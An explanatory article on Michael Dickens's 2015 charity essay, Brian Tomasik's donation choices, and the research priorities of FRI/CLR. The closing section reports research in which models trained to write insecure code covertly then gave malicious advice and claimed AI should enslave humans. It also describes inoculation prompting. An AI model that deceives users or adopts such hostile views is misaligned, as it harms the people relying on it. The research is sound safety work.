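# "Charities I Would Like to See" and the projects Brian Tomasik asked for

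## Who wrote "Charities I Would Like to See", and who Brian Tomasik is

Michael Dickens wrote "Charities I Would Like to See", a short essay from September 2015 about charities that did not exist but that he might have funded if they had. Readers sometimes credit it to Brian Tomasik, an American essayist who writes about reducing suffering in people, animals and any minds that may exist in the future. Tomasik did publish requests for new organisations and new research, but under other titles. Both men write for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out, with evidence and arithmetic, how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good.

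The evidence that Dickens wrote *Charities I Would Like to See* (2015) is solid. The piece appears under his username, dated 20 September 2015, in a mirror of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A bibliography on Pablo Stafforini's website also names Dickens, with a date one day earlier. Dickens lists the piece among his own related writings in *My Cause Selection* (2015), a long essay on where to give his money that year.

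No comparable evidence connects the title with Tomasik. In July 2026, the index of his website had about two hundred entries, none with this title. However, the index omits at least one page on the site, *My Donations Past and Present*, and Tomasik has rearranged his work more than once. He moved the better posts from an old blog to the main site in late 2013, as he explained in *Posts moved to "Essays on Reducing Suffering"* (2013), and changed the site's domain a year later. Web archives of the two domains could therefore hold a lost or renamed page. The attribution to Dickens rests on the surviving pages, not on a search of those archives.

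Similar titles add to the confusion. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, published *Charities we'd like to see* (2015) less than a month after Dickens's essay, but it was looking for evidence-backed programmes that could join its list of top charities. Tomasik's own most similar title is *Charities* (2009), a forum thread about what $15,000 could do.

### Dickens's four proposals

Dickens is a hedonistic utilitarian. He holds that enjoyable experience is good, that unpleasant experience is bad, and that people should bring about the best balance of the two, whoever has the experiences. He concludes that the best possible outcome is a universe full of beings that feel as much joy as possible for their whole lives, which many people find odd. He calls this outcome universal eudaimonia, and one of his four proposals is that somebody should promote it. As a start, he suggested a fund to pay David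 Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, to do whatever he likes.

The happy animal farm was the closest thing to that universe possible with present technology. Dickens proposed using rats because they are small and cheap to keep, he had no doubt that they are sentient, and people know roughly what makes them happy.

Dickens also estimated the farm's cost, using best guesses from Emily Cutts Worthington, who knew more about keeping rats than he did. Upkeep came to about $5 per rat per month. One person working a few hours a week could look after 100 rats, and Dickens valued that person's time at $500 a month, or another $5 per rat. The total was $10 per rat per month, or $120 a year. He assumed that the keepers would put each rat down once its health began to fail, so a year of rat life would yield close to one quality-adjusted life year, the health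 economists' unit for a year lived in full health. If a happy rat is half as happy as a happy human, two rat years equal one human year and cost $240. That is eight times the cost of deworming treatments, which by his figure bought a year of healthy human life for about $30.

Dickens warned readers not to take the numbers literally, but they surprised him. He had expected helping rats to be very cost-effective because, in his experience, the less people care about a group, the easier that group is to help.

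The unfavourable verdict is more robust than his caution suggests. If a happy rat-year is worth a fraction *w* of a happy human year, one human-equivalent year costs $120/*w*. Even if rats count fully (*w* = 1), that is $120, four times the cost of deworming, and a rat would have to be four times as happy as a human for the farm to match deworming. Free labour would not close the gap, because upkeep alone costs $60 a year per rat, or $120 per human-equivalent year at Dickens's own weight of one half. To match deworming at that weight, the farm would have to keep each rat for $15 a year in total.

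The comparison also depends on a moral premise. Deworming helps people who already exist, while the farm creates new animals so that they can be happy, and Dickens counts a year of that happiness the same as a year of health restored to a sick child. Someone who thinks that creating happy beings has little or no value will not be persuaded by cheaper rat food.

His other two proposals do not depend on that premise. One was humane insecticides, which would kill the same insects faster or less painfully. Dickens simply linked to an essay by Tomasik for this one and admitted he knew very little about the subject. It appealed to him because there are so many insects and almost nobody was working on it. He tended to prefer projects that teach donors something or affect the far future, and he thought this one would probably do neither, though its short-term effects could be extremely large.

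The last was an organisation for what he called high-leverage values spreading. It would look for the few people whose opinions matter most, such as AI researchers, and persuade them to care about animals, whereas ordinary advocates try to persuade the public. If those researchers later build a superintelligent system, their concern for animals might affect what it does. The organisation might also approach researchers in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, because their results could drastically change animals' lives. Dickens added that he had become much more willing to give to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI research charity, now that its executive director valued non-human animals. He was less sure about values spreading in general. In *My Cause Selection*, he weakly favoured preventing global catastrophes over values spreading, but left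 open whether the high-leverage kind might be better still.

### What the commenters made of it

The essay had a rough reception. One reader reread it to check whether it was a parody, and warned that they would stop mentioning effective altruism to most people they knew if ideas like the rat farm became popular in the movement. Dickens replied that he had been unsure about posting the essay and that doing so had probably been a mistake. Others told him not to be discouraged. Later in the discussion, a participant who appears to be Dickens argued more firmly that reading Tomasik's public essays on wild animals had mattered more to him than learning about GiveWell, and that Tomasik would never have written them if he had worried much about public relations.

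The sharpest dispute over the merit of the ideas concerned the weight of one half. A commenter pointed out that a human brain weighs 1,300 to 1,400 grams and a rat's about 2, and saw no reason to put the two animals' capacity for vivid experience within even two orders of magnitude of each other. At any weight below one hundredth, the farm costs more than $12,000 per human-equivalent year. Another commenter wanted to treat the ratio of brain masses as the minimum gap between the two animals, which raises the price to $78,000 or more.

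The defence, apparently from Dickens, was that the brain structures behind happiness are similar in rats and humans, and that rats react to pleasure and pain much as humans do. Most of what the human brain adds is for high-level thought, which seemed to him to have little to do with how good or bad he felt. He allowed that sentience might increase steeply with the number of neurons. The critic answered that many things without consciousness also react to stimuli, and that being satisfied with one's life, as opposed to merely not being in pain, does take thought. Another reader introspected and reached the opposite conclusion from Dickens. The exchange didn't settle the question, and it is hard to see how it could have, since each side was generalising from one person's experience.

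Some objections were more practical. One commenter wrote that a keeper would have to watch an animal to an unreasonable degree to tell when it was suffering, and that rats did not evolve for bliss. Someone suggested bees, which are even smaller and whose honey could cover the cost of keeping them, but people know even less about what makes a bee's life go well, or whether it can. Humane insecticides were received more favorably. One reader imagined a business that sold them, but then realized that farmers would have to want the product.

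The same reader, a utilitarian who leaned towards preventing extreme suffering, thought the risk that some of the tiny happy beings would suddenly start to feel serious pain quickly outweighed the expected benefit. Tomasik would probably make a similar objection.

### Tomasik's turn towards suffering

Tomasik was born in 1987. He began writing philosophical essays in 2003, when a high-school English teacher assigned a weekly 500-word journal entry, and continued after the class ended. In June 2006 he wrote to David Pearce with questions about Pearce's book-length manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*. According to Tomasik's history of his site, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, Pearce's first thought was to get him a website, and Pearce soon reserved a domain. Tomasik at first published there under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst.

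Tomasik earned a computer science degree from Swarthmore College in 2009 and worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, until 2013. According to his short biography, he helped start the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) that year, a research group on future suffering that was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. The EA Forum's profile of him describes his 2006 essay on why activists should consider making lots of money as the first explicit argument for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The same profile suggests that he did more than perhaps anyone else to establish wild-animal welfare as a field. The profile is the effective altruism movement's own reference page and is sympathetic to him, though the discussion under Dickens's essay also supports this view.

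Until 2006 Tomasik was, in his own description, a very ordinary utilitarian in the style of the philosopher Peter Singer. He believed that creating new happiness was a moral priority, even in organisms that did not yet exist. Dickens would later write from more or less the same position. Then Tomasik thought about how bad suffering can be, read more of Pearce, and met a friend who held that no amount of happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. He came to think that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of something like torture. In 2008 he changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering", because he no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism and thought the word "utilitarianism" put people off, whereas almost everyone favours reducing suffering.

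Philosophers now use the term suffering-focused ethics for moral views that give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness. On some of these views, suffering is the only thing that matters morally, while on others it matters more than other things. Tomasik places himself near negative utilitarianism, the view that the better outcome is the one with less suffering.

He illustrates this with a person who lives 80 extremely pleasant years and endures five seconds of torture. That life went very well as a whole, so under a theory that prioritizes people by their lifetime well-being, this person would be among the last to get help. Tomasik looks at each moment separately, so he thinks preventing those five seconds should have very high priority, since somebody was extremely badly off during them. He thinks extreme suffering is bad enough to dominate the sum, even though he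 gives the worst moments no extra weight for being the worst.

On this view, the insecticide project on Dickens's list still makes sense, but the rat farm loses most of its justification. Tomasik thinks a rat loses nothing by never being born, and a rat bred for the farm may suffer badly for some of its life. He also doubts Pearce's programme for reasons that do not depend on valuing happiness less. In *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative* (2016), he argues that machines will probably replace biology within centuries and that rich people already want the relevant technologies for selfish reasons. Altruists would therefore add little by promoting these technologies, and influencing the political and social course of the future may matter more.

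Despite their disagreement, Dickens thanked Tomasik for answering his questions and discussing ideas. But he decided not to fund Tomasik's institute (FRI) or Animal Ethics, a charity concerned with animals in nature that Tomasik also supported. He passed over both because the only public activity he could see was publishing essays, and he could not tell how much good the essays did. He added that he would consider the two groups more seriously if they were more open about how they spent donors' money.

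### The terms of Tomasik's requests

Wild-animal suffering is the suffering of animals in nature from causes such as hunger, disease, predation and early death. Wild animals vastly outnumber farmed ones, and many species produce far more young than can survive, so a short life and a painful death may be typical. How much suffering this amounts to depends on which animals can feel, and whether insects can is still disputed.

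People often resist the idea because nature is beautiful. Tomasik heard this objection from a stranger in a waiting room in 2013 and wrote about it the same day, calling it "beauty-driven morality". He did not think he could refute it, because he attributed the disagreement to how brains are wired. But he noted that nature's beauty is easiest to see from a distance, in whole ecosystems, and fades when one pictures a predator tearing open an individual gazelle that is still conscious. He also recommended compromise with people who hold the view.

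An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Tomasik's examples include humans carrying wildlife to other planets, and future computers running vast numbers of simulated minds that can suffer. Such outcomes may be unlikely, but he takes them seriously because he reasons in terms of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one per cent chance of preventing 10,000 days of agony is worth as much as preventing 100 days for certain.

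The same calculation can give a negative result. Suppose that a project has a 60 per cent chance of preventing 100 days of agony and a 40 per cent chance of causing 200 days of it. Its expected value is 60 − 80 = −20 days, so a donor does better to keep the money, even though the project will probably succeed. Tomasik faced this problem with real charities such as MIRI, and for years he went back and forth on whether it did more good than harm.

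## The 2009 search for a charity to fund

In July 2009 Tomasik, still posting as Alan Dawrst, asked on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, what a charity could do with an extra $15,000. He had planned to invest his earnings until he was older and surer of his priorities. But Microsoft, where he started work that year, matched its employees' gifts to American public charities up to a yearly limit, and he didn't want to waste the match.

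Tomasik most wanted to fund an organisation that would promote concern for the suffering of wild animals among academics or the general public, but none seemed to exist. He offered seed money to anyone who would register one, even if it was only a legal shell for passing $15,000 on to good research or outreach. An existing animal-welfare charity could also host the work. Nobody in the public discussion took up the offer, and Animal Ethics, which does roughly this work, did not appear until 2013.

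Tomasik's one firm condition was that the money pay for work that would not otherwise happen. Suppose a researcher has an 80 per cent chance of winning a government grant for a $15,000 study. A donor who pays first raises the chance that the study happens from 80 to 100 per cent, so the $15,000 buys, in expectation, a fifth of a study, and a whole study effectively costs $75,000. The government can spend the unused grant on something else, but probably not on anything Tomasik would have picked. He therefore asked charities to name the additional projects his money would make possible and explain how those projects would reduce expected suffering.

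### Leaflets, slaughter and AI research

In case no wild-animal group turned up, Tomasik named three alternatives. One was Vegan Outreach, a small charity that handed out leaflets about factory farming, often at universities. He had estimated that each dollar donated prevented between 2 and 358 slaughters, and between 100 days and 51 years of life on a farm. He cared more about the people the leaflets recruited, some of whom might eventually worry about wild animals too.

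Wild animals were also the source of his doubts. Vegetarianism might increase their numbers, for instance if farmland became habitat. If those animals' lives are bad enough, the leaflets could cause more suffering than they prevent. New activists might also decide that humans should never interfere with nature. Tomasik guessed that few would, since people with views that strict were probably vegan already. By 2014 he was more worried, because the new vegetarians and vegans he met outside rationalist circles were always environmental preservationists, and his views on wild animals usually appalled them more than they appalled meat-eaters.

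Humane slaughter was the cautious option. Better welfare rules would leave the number of farmed animals roughly unchanged, so they would have little effect on wildlife. His example was a campaign by the Humane Society to bring birds under the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act, an American law on the killing of livestock. American slaughterhouses killed about 9 billion chickens in 2008. Over 20 years that makes 180 billion, which Tomasik rounded to 200 billion. If the law made each death a quarter less painful, the benefit would equal the prevention of 50 billion slaughters. He then supposed that $10 million would raise the campaign's chance of success by 50 percentage points:

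(50 billion × 0.5) ÷ $10 million = 2,500 slaughters per dollar

That is seven times his highest figure for Vegan Outreach. But only the yearly number of chickens is a statistic. The 20 years were his guess at how long it would take meat grown from cells to replace chicken farming, and the quarter was a guess about weak enforcement. He had one comparison for the price, a California ballot campaign that had raised $10.6 million and had also relied on a lot of volunteer labour. He noted that the result would still beat Vegan Outreach's best case at a price of $65 million. But if $10 million raised the chance of success by only 5 points, the figure would be 250 per dollar, below Vegan Outreach's highest figure of 358.

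Tomasik himself listed other weaknesses: success does not rise linearly with spending, and a count of slaughters leaves out most of the benefit of vegetarianism, which comes from sparing animals life on the farm. Despite the 2,500 figure, he also called humane slaughter the option with low expected value, because he thought it would do less than leaflets to change how society sees animals.

A member, LadyMorgana, later disputed this in Tomasik's thread. She thought that growing up under a law against something shapes people more than talking to a stranger with a leaflet. Welfare reform also fits with helping wild animals, whereas campaigns for veganism sometimes rely on arguments for leaving animals alone. Tomasik replied that leaflets create the people who lobby for such laws. Neither had any data on long-term attitudes, although the choice between the two charities largely depended on those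 attitudes.

When readers recommended New Harvest, a charity that supports meat grown from cells, Tomasik also judged it by its effect on attitudes. He thought it was a solid organisation, but that a technical fix would do less to spread concern for animals, and that without factory farms activists would lose their easiest way of getting people to care about animals at all.

His last candidate was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the research charity that later became MIRI. It worked towards "friendly AI", meaning a superhuman system that would act in humanity's interest. Tomasik had no estimate for SIAI. He asked what research his money would fund, whether that research would happen anyway, and whether he could direct it towards topics such as terrible futures or how to make decisions in an infinite universe. Two weeks later, after many private emails, he was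 leaning towards SIAI.

### The case for speculative research

Tomasik started from the idea that a discovery can easily overturn a donor's priorities. His own had changed a few years earlier, when he realised that animals can feel pain. If some other kind of being also turned out to suffer, and these beings outnumbered all those already known to suffer many times over, preventing their suffering could become more important than everything else on his list.

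The far future could change the ranking in the same way, since humans who spread through space might affect far more sentient beings than will ever live on Earth. Tomasik agreed that SIAI's influence would probably be tiny and that friendly AI might well never work, but the possible success was so large that it still dominated his calculation.

The argument can hold even if research is unlikely to find a much better cause, but not if the chance is too small. As an invented example, suppose that donors will spend $1 million on a cause where each dollar prevents one day of agony, and that $15,000 of research has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a cause a thousand times better. In expectation, the research would prevent about 10 million additional days of agony (0.01 × 999 × 1 million), while the same $15,000 spent directly would prevent 15,000. If the chance were one in a million, the research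 would prevent only about 1,000 additional days, and the donor should not fund it. The argument also assumes that the donors will act on what the researchers find.

That assumption bothered Tomasik too. Very few people shared his values, and knowledge might do no good, or even cause harm, if people with other values used it. A friendly AI might fill the universe with wildlife if its builders had given little thought to animals or admired wild nature for its own sake. At some point, then, spreading concern for animals might be better than paying for research on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

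He gave two reasons for choosing SIAI anyway. Several people there leaned strongly utilitarian, so their values were much closer to his than the general public's were. He could also earmark the gift, with SIAI agreeing to spend it on one named project. SIAI would probably not have chosen the topic on its own, so the research was unlikely to happen without him.

### Arepo's multipliers

The most persistent critic in Tomasik's thread was a member called Arepo, who objected that errors in guessed numbers compound. He began with Vegan Outreach, which assumed that a tenth of Americans would read its leaflets and that up to 2.5 per cent of those readers would become vegetarian. Arepo called these figures basically fabrications. Some converts might have been about to give up meat anyway, and others might have intended to give it up but not done so.

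Tomasik answered that a donor should still choose by expected value. A charity with a 20 per cent chance of producing 60 units of good, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 12 units, so it is a better choice than one certain to produce 10.

Arepo replied the next day with a list of eight problems with the leaflet estimate. He gave each a discount at the harsh end of what he found plausible and multiplied the discounts. The product was 0.000378, so a benefit that Tomasik priced at $1 might really cost $2,645. Arepo accepted Tomasik's principle but thought that visible uncertainties usually come with hidden ones. He imagined giving a starving beggar $10 today, or sending him $21 tomorrow by a courier who had an even chance of keeping it all. Sending the courier has the higher expected value, at $10.50. That value fell to $4.37 when Arepo allowed for a dishonest friend, a misunderstanding,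 an accident, a sudden temptation and the possibility that the beggar finds food in the meantime. Most of the drop comes from the last possibility, which he put at one half.

Arepo listed seventeen discounts for SIAI. One applied only if Tomasik believed in the Christian God, and Tomasik put the chance of Christianity at far below 1 per cent. Arepo did not multiply out the other sixteen, but their product is about one in 29 million. They included a factor of 1/8 because SIAI already had rich backers, and 1/100 because the problem might be a poor use of resources even if SIAI solved it. Arepo admitted that some of the discounts might overlap.

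Tomasik conceded several of the points but said they made no difference, because even a discount of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) would leave work on humanity's future far ahead of Arepo's comparison, the Fred Hollows charity, which treats blindness. That discount is roughly 35 million times harsher than the one from Arepo's own list, so arguing over the list would not have changed the conclusion. Their main disagreement was over whether a huge imagined payoff should outweigh any amount of doubt.

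Multiplying by fractions also can't turn a benefit into a harm, however much it shrinks the benefit, and this limitation turned out to matter more. Any harm from SIAI's work might be as astronomically large as the benefit. Arepo touched on this when he suggested that the end of all life in the solar system might be a good thing, but he entered it as another discount, of 3/4. Within about a year, the possibility of such harm had become Tomasik's main worry.

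### The earmarked gift

By mid-August Tomasik had committed to SIAI for one year. His 2009 donation funded work on a topic more focused on suffering than the work SIAI would otherwise have done.

SIAI soon opened a similar arrangement to other donors. In a Christmas Day blog post, *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), Tomasik wrote that donors could choose individual papers to fund and that SIAI would match gifts until the end of February, up to a total of $100,000. Five supporters had put up the matching money. Anyone giving at least $1,000 could also discuss a new topic with Anna Salamon of SIAI's staff. Tomasik suggested a study of which computations count as suffering.

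Each proposal had a price. A paper on anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe anything, would cost $5,960, made up of $1,400 for conference fees, flights and a motel, and $4,560 for 1.9 months of a researcher's time at $2,400 a month. SIAI normally allowed 1.25 months for a conference paper but added 50% because this one would draw on so many fields. At that price, a donor with $12,000 could fund two such papers.

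It is less clear what Tomasik's own money funded. SIAI staff described one project he was funding as a paper on acausal trade, the idea that agents who cannot communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other's choices. The paper would also cover how much it matters which decision theory an advanced AI uses. In a comment under the *SIAI Matching Challenge* post, Tomasik described a series of papers on roughly what AI would mean for wild animals, reworked to interest people who cared less about them. He left out farmed animals because he thought an AI would surely abolish factory farming. The papers were unfinished, and he promised to publicise them when they were done.

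In his later account of the gift, Tomasik names no finished paper. Carl Shulman wrote for SIAI, and the nearest candidate in the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* is *Which Consequentialism? Machine Ethics and Moral Divergence*. But Shulman and his co-authors presented it in October 2009, two months before Tomasik called his papers incomplete. The money may have paid for drafts or ideas that fed into other work. This is a disappointing result for a donor who had asked charities to say exactly what his $15,000 would add.

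### Second thoughts about SIAI

In 2010 Tomasik stopped giving to SIAI and went back to supporting Vegan Outreach, to which he had made small monthly gifts from 2005 to 2007. SIAI wanted to prevent human extinction, and he had begun to fear that doing so would cause more harm than good, since surviving humans might spread suffering across space. He was also unsure whether a friendly AI would lead to less suffering than a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of an AI that pursues a pointless goal at everyone's expense. In August 2011, when another forum member imagined a civilisation that routinely tortured sentient beings in virtual worlds, Tomasik replied that this was one reason he was wary of humanity's survival.

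| Year | Main recipient | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | SIAI | An earmarked project closer to his own concerns |
| 2010–2011 | Vegan Outreach | Concern for farmed animals might spread to wild ones |
| 2012 | Vegan Outreach, for adverts promoting vegetarianism | Striking results from Nick Cooney of The Humane League, another animal charity |
| 2013 | Effective Animal Activism, later Animal Charity Evaluators | More leverage per dollar than the charities it recommended |

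Tomasik later said these gifts were $12,000 a year, the most Microsoft would match, although in 2011 he had said the limit was about $15,000. *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (riceissa, 2018) lists totals of $36,000 to Vegan Outreach and $12,000 to Animal Charity Evaluators, which fit the lower figure. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $26,010 from him, which looks too high for a single year's gift. MIRI includes matching funds in at least some of its totals, so this one is most likely $12,000 from him, $12,000 from Microsoft and some smaller donations.

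Tomasik saved the rest of his money, partly for work that no charity was funding. In July 2011 he gave examples: students could research wild-animal welfare or whether insects suffer, writers could popularise existing findings, and somebody could still start the wild-animal organisation. He remembered campus jobs paying $8 an hour. At that wage, $15,000 would pay for 1,875 hours, close to a year of full-time work.

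By 2014 he had changed his mind about MIRI again and thought it probably did a great deal of good, though with a wide range of possible outcomes. He reasoned that a well-designed AI could benefit both people who want a happier universe and people who want one with less suffering, because each side might get much of what it wanted through compromise. He did not have the same confidence in work on other catastrophes, and he considered efforts to help humanity recover from disasters quite harmful. He therefore preferred MIRI to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied a broader range of risks.

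Even so, he endorsed donations to MIRI, though they were not the main use of his own resources. After so many reversals, he thought people who wanted to reduce suffering should spend several years studying the underlying questions before putting much into activism, and he planned to do that research himself at FRI.

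## The ranked research list and the priorities of the Center on Long-Term Risk

In 2009 Tomasik asked for a group that would promote concern for wild animals. Four years later he helped start a group with a broader subject, suffering in the future. On 11 July 2013 he opened a Facebook poll to choose its name, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, and FRI began that month. He left Microsoft in October to concentrate on research. Dickens's essay came out two years later, so it cannot have prompted any of this.

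According to his résumé, Tomasik wrote essays for FRI, raised its entire 2015 budget and hired its first full-time employee. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), the notes of an interview about which beings are conscious, identifies him as FRI's Research Lead. He later became an adviser.

### Who wrote the list

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions* preserves FRI's requests for research. It gives four main topics a priority score out of ten and leaves the rest unscored. FRI invited readers to help with the research. Some topics needed original thinking, while others only required reading existing work and summarising it on Wikipedia.

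The page is unsigned and refers to Tomasik in the third person. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, an index of its output, lists the page under 2015 with the organisation as author. Staff continued to edit it, adding a subpage with a bibliography in 2016, and the introduction now uses a name the group adopted only in 2020.

Tomasik's interests are easy to recognise in the list, especially in the entry on whether fundamental physics contains suffering, a question few other people take seriously. The ethics entries are closer to academic philosophy and have their own scores, so somebody else may have written them. Tomasik probably shaped the list, but there is no good evidence that he wrote the whole text or chose the scores.

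### Controlled and uncontrolled AI

The only topic rated 10 was whether an AI under human control would cause more or less suffering than one that had escaped it. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had studied what different AI futures would mean for human flourishing, but few people had studied what they would mean for suffering. Tomasik had sketched some guesses, and FRI wanted a thorough research programme.

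An AI would spend part of its resources on whatever it ultimately values and the rest on instrumental work, such as learning and building. FRI wanted to know how large each part would be, and whether all advanced AIs would do much the same instrumental work regardless of their goals. It also wanted to know what might suffer during that work. Animal-like robots might suffer more than microscopic machines doing the same job, and an AI might run huge numbers of simulations for science.

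A simple model shows how these questions fit together. Suppose that an AI has *R* units of resources and spends a share *g* of them on what it values. Each unit causes *v* units of suffering when the AI spends it that way, and *i* units when it goes to instrumental work. Total suffering is then:

*R* × [(1 − *g*) × *i* + *g* × *v*]

Paperclips can't feel, so for a paperclip maximizer *v* = 0. If it spends a tenth of its resources on instrumental work and *i* = 2, the total is 0.2*R*. People in control of an AI might insist on gentler methods, say *i* = 1, but some of them might also want simulated wildlife or other minds that sometimes suffer. With the same split and *v* = 0.2, their total is 0.28*R*, which is worse than the paperclip maximizer's. With *v* = 0.1 it is 0.19*R*, which is slightly better. A small change in *v* therefore reverses the comparison, and nobody knows the real values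 even roughly.

FRI also thought two categories of AI were too few. Human control could mean democracy, dictatorship or economic competition, and an uncontrolled AI could be a single system that maximises something or a society of agents.

FRI suggested looking for ways to make AI "fail safe", which would be useful even if nobody ever answered the main question. A fail-safe system that does not achieve human goals would at least not cause astronomical suffering. Engineers design lifts this way, with brakes that clamp on if the cable snaps, leaving the passengers stuck but alive. In 2016 FRI argued for prioritizing such measures because bad AI outcomes may differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. Most safety researchers were also aiming for one highly specific good outcome, so preventing the worst outcomes was more neglected. Such safeguards are hard to design because the designer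 has to know which failures lead to suffering, and the safeguard has to keep working when much of the system has failed.

### The other topics

Suffering-focused ethics scored 8. FRI wanted overviews, better Wikipedia articles, surveys of how many people hold such views, and a defence of antifrustrationism. This is the philosopher Christoph Fehige's theory that a frustrated preference is bad but a satisfied one is no better than having no preference, so making someone thirsty and then giving them a drink achieves nothing. Another question was what to conclude when someone says they would accept a day of torture for ten extra happy years. They might answer differently under torture than at home in front of a computer, and it is not obvious which answer should count.

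AI takeoff, the transition to a world with very powerful AI, scored 6. In a "hard" takeoff, one system or small team improves its AI so quickly that it can take over the world. In a "soft" takeoff, AI spreads through the whole economy. FRI asked how likely each was, who would build the first general AI and whether MIRI's work was too theoretical. It also listed arguments for and against open-source AI. Publishing the code would let more people look for problems, but also let malicious people run the system and leave less time to solve the control problem.

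Anthropic reasoning scored 4. Its best-known application is the doomsday argument, which treats each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. There is a 95 per cent chance that a random draw is not among the first 5 per cent. If about 100 billion people have been born so far, the total will therefore probably stay below 2 trillion, which is too few for a civilisation that fills the galaxy. Many thinkers reject the argument but disagree about what is wrong with it. The argument matters to people who work on the far future because their work is worth much less if that future is unlikely to happen.

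The unscored topics included wild animals, international cooperation on dangerous technology, whether humans are kinder than the average alien civilisation, and which actions are good across many possible futures. Readers could also choose their own topic.

### Mike Johnson's criticism

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *More research questions on suffering-focused ethics* lists further ethics questions. One of them, which processes count as suffering in the morally relevant sense, has a score of only 5. In July 2017 Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, which promotes a rival theory of consciousness, argued on the EA Forum that FRI could not achieve its goal without answering this question.

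Johnson, drawing mostly on Tomasik's essays, attributed analytic functionalism to FRI. On this view, consciousness is just the functions that a brain performs. "Conscious" is a vague word, like "alive", and people have some freedom in where they draw the line. Johnson's main complaint was that such a theory cannot resolve disagreements. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, like Tomasik, thought of minds as computations, but he was confident that animals do not suffer. Johnson saw no hope that functionalists could agree about artificial minds if they could not agree about dogs.

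Johnson also asked readers to imagine shaking a bag of popcorn. Under a sufficiently contrived interpretation, the kernels' movements correspond to the steps of a program that simulates someone in agony, while under other interpretations they correspond to something harmless. Tomasik had already granted that there is no objective fact about which computation a physical system performs. Johnson concluded that, on that view, there is also no objective fact about whether the system suffers. His own group assumed that every experience corresponds to a precise mathematical object whose symmetry determines how pleasant the experience is.

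Kaj Sotala, who worked at FRI, replied that he had not adopted Tomasik's view of consciousness and that none of the three papers he was preparing relied on it. Another staff member wrote that people on the team disagreed about the issue. Tomasik said his focus on extreme suffering came from a visceral feeling, and that he would keep that focus even if consciousness turned out to be a real, objective property. One commenter judged the popcorn by a test borrowed from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, under which a process contributes to a computation only if access to it would help somebody solve the problem faster. Popcorn fails the test because whoever interprets the kernels has to do all the computation.

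I think these replies defend most of FRI's research but not its top question. Nobody can compare the suffering of robots and microscopic machines without some way to tell which of them suffers, and Tomasik's feeling about extreme suffering does not help with that. Johnson offered an alternative, but he admitted that nobody yet knew whether its predictions were right.

### From s-risks to bargaining

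By then FRI had begun to describe its work differently. In September 2016 David Althaus and Lukas Gloor published *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering: A Neglected Priority*. They objected to the usual framing of the future as a choice between extinction and utopia, because humanity could survive without reaching a utopia, and futures in which humans die out could also differ greatly in how much suffering they contain. In June 2017 Max Daniel, FRI's executive director, introduced s-risks to a wider audience in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, and described reducing them as FRI's main focus.

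The next question was how an s-risk might come about on purpose. An AI might, for example, threaten to create suffering unless another AI gives in. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a remedy in unpublished work at FRI in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post and developed it further in 2018.

Suppose a rival threatens to torture a thousand simulated minds unless an AI hands over some territory. The AI gives in nine times out of ten, and in the tenth case the rival carries out the threat. Now suppose the AI's designers had also made it care just as strongly about preserving a worthless file. The rival loses nothing by threatening the file instead, because it still gets the territory nine times out of ten, but in the tenth case it only deletes a file. This works only if the rival believes the AI cares about the file, and if the AI doesn't become more willing to give in,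 which would attract more threats.

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later published a more general and formal version called "safe Pareto improvements" (SPIs). These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with.

FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on 6 March 2020. CLR (2020) explained that the old name was "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group, and that British law restricts the word "institute". That law mattered because the group had moved to London. Staff and friends thought of more than 600 names. They left out "suffering" because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism in the present.

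The group had also hired a new research director, Jesse Clifton, and published a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The agenda covered technical and political ways to prevent conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society, and drew on fields from game theory to international relations. Work on multi-agent systems also came first in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Priority areas* (2020). CLR now marks that page as an archive and the old ranked list as out of date.

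### CLR in 2025 and 2026

Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and one of his two successors, Mia Taylor, left in August. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Tristan Cook stayed on as managing director and Niels Warncke led the empirical research. CLR wanted to raise $400,000 to hire three to five people, pay for computing and keep a year's reserves.

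The departures hurt the Center on Long-Term Risk's community work more than its research. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center had aimed to become known as a leader in one area relevant to s-risks by the end of the year. It came close with work on "personas", the characters a language model can take on. Jan Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked unrelated questions, the models then produced malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on it.

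The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. CLR's researchers turned a similar idea into a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, and they remove it afterwards. The instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which seems to reduce how much training changes the model as a whole. However, prompts that resemble the training instruction can still bring the behaviour back. CLR cares about this because a malicious AI might cause suffering deliberately, whereas most misaligned AIs would probably be indifferent to it.

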